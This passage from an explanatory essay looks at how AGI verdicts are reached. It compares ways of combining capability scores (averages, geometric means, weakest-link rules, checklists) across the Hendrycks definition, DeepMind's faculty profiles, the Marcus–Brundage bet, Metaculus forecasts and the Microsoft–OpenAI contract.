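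The evidence for LeCun's preference for predicting embeddings is mixed. In earlier tests, models of the V-JEPA type showed surprise at impossible events while pixel generators stayed close to chance, according to the review of past work in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026). That advantage disappears on IntPhys 2. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers to pick out impossible events from the models' internal representations. The classifiers did about equally well with video generators and embedding models, scoring roughly 55–68%. In November, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reported about 58% for a large V-JEPA 2 with a similar method. A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so even these modest scores may overstate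 how well the models can apply what they encode.

These later results are for research models, so they provide little evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro do support the critics of 2024, because models that could summarise an hour-long film were barely better than chance at detecting when a ball rolled through a brick.

Earlier benchmarks of this kind all left out the sounds that physical events make. *Predicting Sight and Sound* introduces IntPhys-X, a benchmark of paired clips that a model can tell apart only by using picture and sound together. The benchmark scores models without asking them questions in words, so skill with language can't make up for poor perception.

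### Watching while acting

Most of these tests use recordings, but Rasheed and colleagues also had models find objects in simulated rooms using only a view from the agent's position. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 78% of attempts, and the other five models in 48–70%. In one room, only Astra found the pillow, after backing away from an obstacle and going around it.

This is closer to live video than answering questions about a finished clip, because each action changes what the model receives next. But the simulated room stays still while the model works out its next move, unlike a real kitchen. GPT-4o could respond to speech in about a third of a second, which is fast enough for conversation but leaves very little time to catch a falling cup. Newer models do better on hard questions by reasoning for many seconds or minutes. A model that has to keep up with live events can't use much of that reasoning,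 so its scores on recorded video probably overstate how well it would follow the same scene live.

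## How separate gaps are turned into a verdict

Some current models can complete a week's worth of programming, but they learn no lasting skill from it and can't pick up a cup. People who agree on all of these results can still disagree about how close such a model is to AGI, because they may combine the results differently.

### Averages, weakest links and lists

In an average, strengths make up for weaknesses. Under a weakest-link rule, a system is only as general as its worst ability. With a checklist, each item has its own pass mark, and the system has to pass most of the items.

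A geometric mean falls between an average and a strict weakest-link rule. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ it is

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n)^{1/n}$$

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a single zero makes the result zero. The table compares a lopsided system with an even one:

| | Nine abilities at 100%, one at zero | All ten abilities at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 75% |
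| Geometric mean | 0% | 75% |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 75% |
| Abilities at 80% or better | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The lopsided system does better on the average and the list, and the even one does better on the other two. The lopsided system would suit an office that can give the missing tenth of the work to a person, but it is useless if every task needs all ten abilities.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets excellent mathematics hide a complete lack of memory. Fourati's alternative is a family of means with adjustable strictness $p$:

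$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls without limit, only the weakest ability counts. Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

Both models have a zero among their scores, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one hundredth would give about 39%. No memory test could distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of one hundredth, so the 16% depends more on an arbitrary constant than on GPT-5. The 24% also depends partly on that constant.

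A strict weakest-link rule would also put the general intelligence of Henry Molaison, a patient who could store hardly any new facts, near zero, even though he scored 112 on an intelligence test. An average has the opposite fault, because a disability that kept him from almost every job would barely lower his score. Requiring a moderate minimum for each ability and a high average seems better than either rule.

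### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the average. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and it takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, so memory tests form a cluster. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Henning points out in *Continual Learning* that the theory describes how scores vary together but doesn't explain why.

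Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
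| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model dates from 2024. The GPT-4 in the table accepted only text, so GPT-4o, which also handled images and sound, would presumably have scored between the two.

GPT-5 got its four points for vision from perception, where it earned two out of four, and from generating images and video, where it earned two out of three. It scored zero for visual reasoning and for searching a complicated picture. Video has no category of its own. Describing a clip and noticing a physically impossible event count as vision, while following a whole film counts as working memory.

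The tasks for storing memories include recalling what somebody discussed yesterday and applying a format agreed earlier in the week. ChatGPT could already do a little of this in 2024 using saved notes, so a score of zero makes sense only if notes don't count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long context windows and retrieval systems as "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to cover for a weakness. They suggest that real long-term memory might be an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights. That is a reasonable guess about engineering but harder to defend as a scoring rule, because an office manager who needs the assistant to remember the Porto factory's August closure doesn't care where the date is stored.

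The ability to complete long projects hardly affects the score. Planning is worth one point out of 100, which GPT-5 earned, and the example task is to plan a two-week holiday in three cities with awkward flights. A system could therefore score 100 without finishing a multi-week task. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because they set out to measure a human-level mind rather than economic usefulness.

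### Weights, bodies and missing scores

The theory doesn't require the ten abilities to count equally. If storing memories were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5 would score 44%. If memory storage were left out, it would score 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable, but say they chose equal ones to prioritize breadth. They also warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* usefully distinguishes the theory, which is independent of any argument about AI, from the weights and the adaptation of human tests to machines, which somebody chose for this purpose and ought to disclose.

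Physical skill is a bigger omission. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including touch, smell and coordinated movement, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains. They say they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That doesn't justify leaving out physical skill, because robots lack good hands and also the skill to control the hands they have, and psychologists test that skill in people.

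*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability:

$$G = 0.5\,\bar{g}_{\text{cognitive}} + 0.5\,g_{\text{sensorimotor}}$$

A system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to sense or move would get 50%, while Hendrycks and colleagues would give a system without a body full marks if it passed their ten sets of tests. Half seems too much weight for physical skill, given how little some highly intelligent people have been able to move. But the theory itself provides no way to decide whether the right weight is half, a tenth or zero.

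Knowing how humans score could reduce disagreement about how to weight the areas, but the published totals cover only two models. A score of 100 represents mastery of every area tested, and many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of that.

The models of 2026 have no official scores. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, still uses the published figures. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition describes tasks rather than giving a fixed set of questions, but two graders may reach different totals.

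*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts the missing points by what it would take to earn them. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, expects ordinary engineering to deal with vision, hearing, speed and false recall. On one set of spatial tests, GPT-4o scored 44%, GPT-5 71% and people 89%. Storing memories would need a breakthrough about as large as the one behind o1. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. According to a note on the essay, newer models later made Khoja more confident in that forecast.

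The 95% threshold partly solves the problem of averages. A system that scores below half on any ability can't reach 95%, even if it is perfect at everything else, so the threshold in effect sets a moderate minimum for each ability, which would rule out a system with amnesia.

### Profiles instead of a total

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties and gives no total score. The faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (including planning and the ability to resist distraction), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of people the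 system beats in each faculty.

All four gaps have a place in the scheme. Understanding video is part of perception, and planning, which long tasks need, is an executive function. Continual learning falls under two separate faculties, learning and memory. Control of a body or robot comes under generation, though the paper doesn't specify how much a system without one would lose. The paper treats memory in nearly the opposite way to Hendrycks and colleagues. It measures how well a system keeps track of information over time, by whatever mechanism, and recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools. A system could therefore score on memory by keeping a file of notes. The paper adds that a robust system should keep the new skills it learns.

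The paper acknowledges a drawback to testing whole systems. Intelligence then depends partly on the harness, much as GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 did, and a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of web searching if the system can go online. To address this, the paper proposes giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

The paper gives no total score, but it has a strict rule for combining the results. A system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "behind" means below the median, most people would fail too. With ten unrelated faculties, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would pass. Requiring a system to beat the 20th or 30th percentile on every faculty would be closer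 to what people mean by the breadth of an ordinary mind.

No model has an official profile yet, and the three profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* are of imaginary systems. When Google introduced the paper, it announced a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to build tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, which lacked good ones.

### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

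A list can avoid arguments about faculties by naming things for a system to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up such a list for a bet, which they announced on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agree that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks are:

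1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the *New York Times*, with no invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
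5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
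10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage think ordinary adults could do four of these tasks, experts could do two more, and only the most proficient people could do the other four. Somebody who could do everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score six and fail. A system could pass without writing a prize-worthy book or screenplay, but only if it did everything else, including making the Nobel-level discovery.

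Marcus's earlier list included a kitchen task. He and Brundage dropped physical tasks because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. None of the ten tasks tests whether a system still has a skill months after learning it.

The terms also allow some tailoring to each task, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, as long as there aren't ten completely separate systems. Judges whom both sides accept will decide the outcome. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in an early forecast by 54 people, but that figure is a poor guide now. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and its part in formalising a proof about Navier–Stokes bear directly on tasks 4 and 10, though nobody has submitted either result to the judges.

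### Forecasts and the robot clause

Two much-quoted questions about AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus use a weakest-link rule, which requires a single system to meet every condition. The stricter one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). The other, which Anthony (2020) opened seven months earlier, asks about "weakly general" AI.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
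|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which judges ask difficult questions |
| Knowledge and reasoning | At least 90% on a robust test of working out what pronouns refer to; 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
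| Learning or programming | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | At least 90% on the first try at interview-level problems from APPS, a programming benchmark |
| Robotics | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |
| Median forecast, October 2025 | August 2027 | June to October 2033 |
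| Latest forecast found, spring 2026 | 11 April 2028 | September 2032 |

The spring forecasts come from copies of the questions on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, and predate GPT-6 Astra. The forecast for general AI has changed a lot over the years. When about 1,500 people had answered, the Metaculus median was April 2030, with half the probability between October 2026 and April 2038.

The robot needs to succeed only once, and developers may give it suitable arms. But they can't meet the conditions with four separate programs. The rules Matuschak quotes require a system integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress on the car. Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", which makes sense only if breadth can make up for missing memory.

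By 2025, models such as GPT-4o and o3 were close to meeting the language and reasoning conditions but well behind on robotics, according to a forecasting post that Longterm Wiki summarises. The robotics condition alone can delay the whole forecast. Suppose that forecasters give one system an 80% chance of meeting the other three conditions by the end of 2030, and a 50% chance of assembling the car by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 40%. Adding the robotics condition therefore moves the median date from before the end of 2030 to after it, although the forecast for the other three conditions is unchanged.

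Forecasters seem to expect physical assembly around then. In spring 2026, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, though only 19 people had contributed to it. The robot requirement can't explain the whole gap of almost four and a half years between the two AGI questions, because the stricter question also has a harder conversation test and a programming test.

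A model could fail the Turing tests for being too well behaved or too capable. A judge can expose it by asking for something its developer forbids, or by noticing that it types too fast and knows too much, as commenters complained on a related question, *in what year will we have agi*.

A definition of AGI that leaves out physical work can still lead to a late forecast. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three groups of forecasters. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Its median forecast, from spring 2026, was 2050. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 but gave no definition, so Lee asks how anyone will be able to judge the prediction. The AI Futures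 Project forecasts the automation of programming instead of AGI. It would be a mistake to treat 2027, 2032 and 2050 as forecasts of the same event.

### Tests that nobody ran on GPT-6 Astra

On 10 September 2026, days after Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, AGI Society checked GPT-6 Astra against tests that researchers had proposed since Turing. These included older proposals such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house, the Marcus and Brundage list, and newer benchmarks. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to the desktop test that Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly failed, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench.

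At least two of the proposed tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace test, had never been run on Astra. The Lovelace test checks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain. For both, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Under a weakest-link rule, an untested ability is enough to block a positive verdict, even though the model hasn't failed the test. Under an average, someone has to decide whether to leave out a missing result or count it as zero, and when many results are missing, that decision can affect the verdict more than any single score.

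AGI Society also objects to combining the achievements of different models. OpenAI's proof about Navier–Stokes came from a stronger, unreleased model, so it is good evidence of what OpenAI can build but can't count as one of Astra's discoveries. Metaculus's rule about a single system and the bet's ban on ten separate ones likewise prevent a chess program, a translation program and a robot arm from being counted together as one general intelligence.

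### A contract that depended on the answer

For several years, under agreements between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, a verdict on AGI would have affected which technology Microsoft could use and how the companies shared revenue. 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) traces how the terms changed.

On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided.

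OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to leave the decision to outsiders. But a panel would still have had to interpret a vague definition and decide, for instance, whether physical work counted. Hendrycks and colleagues mention press reports of a different standard, under which AGI was an AI capable of generating $100 billion in profit. A company's accountants could check that, but a product that isn't AGI, such as a successful phone, could earn as much.

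In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the AGI definition and procedure still applied. On 27 April they stopped tying revenue payments to AGI. The payments now run until 2030 regardless of technical progress, and Microsoft's licence, which is no longer exclusive, runs until 2032. So when OpenAI's president welcomed people to "the AGI era" in September, his statement did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

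### Whether the gaps are independent

Critics often present long tasks, lasting learning, a body and video as four separate obstacles. If each had a 70% chance of being overcome by some date, independently of the others, the chance of overcoming all four would be 24%. If all four had the same cause, the chance would be 70%. Anyone who combines the gaps into a forecast therefore has to assume something about how they are related, and multiplying the four chances means assuming they are independent.

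The strongest claim that one gap depends on another is that models can't do long work until they can learn continually. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long context windows fail for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Since then, the length of software tasks that models can finish has risen from about two hours to about a working week, even though their weights stayed fixed in use and so they were not learning continually. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that this length was doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo also moved his forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028.

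This is good evidence against the strong claim, but not against a weaker one. Long programming tasks don't have to wait for continual learning, though some other long jobs might. A task that takes a person a week may take a model hours, so the model may never need to hold a week's worth of context. But six months of dealing with suppliers leaves a much poorer written record than software does, and an assistant that can't learn from that work may still get stuck.

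Several gaps seem to share a cause, which is trouble keeping track of what has happened so far. Saving Astra's reasoning between moves helped it learn unfamiliar games, and a harness that recorded objects and events across frames raised Gemini's score for planning routes from video. Better notes and summaries also help with long programming sessions. Counting these three gaps as separate failures therefore partly counts the same weakness more than once.

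The body looks more independent of the other gaps. Figure trained its household robots without starting from a language model, and language models became far better at mathematics while robots still dropped towels. Better vision should help both language models and robots, but better memory alone won't give a robot a delicate grip.

Human test scores are a doubtful guide here. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Across models, scores for different abilities do rise together, but largely because developers trained the better models with more computing power, so this pattern doesn't show that one ability depends on another.

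Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in its score for storing memories, which rises from zero to 30%. On Hendrycks and colleagues' figures, its average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. If better memory also raised any of the other nine scores, for example by helping the model follow a film or avoid repeating a mistake, even the average would rise by more than three points.
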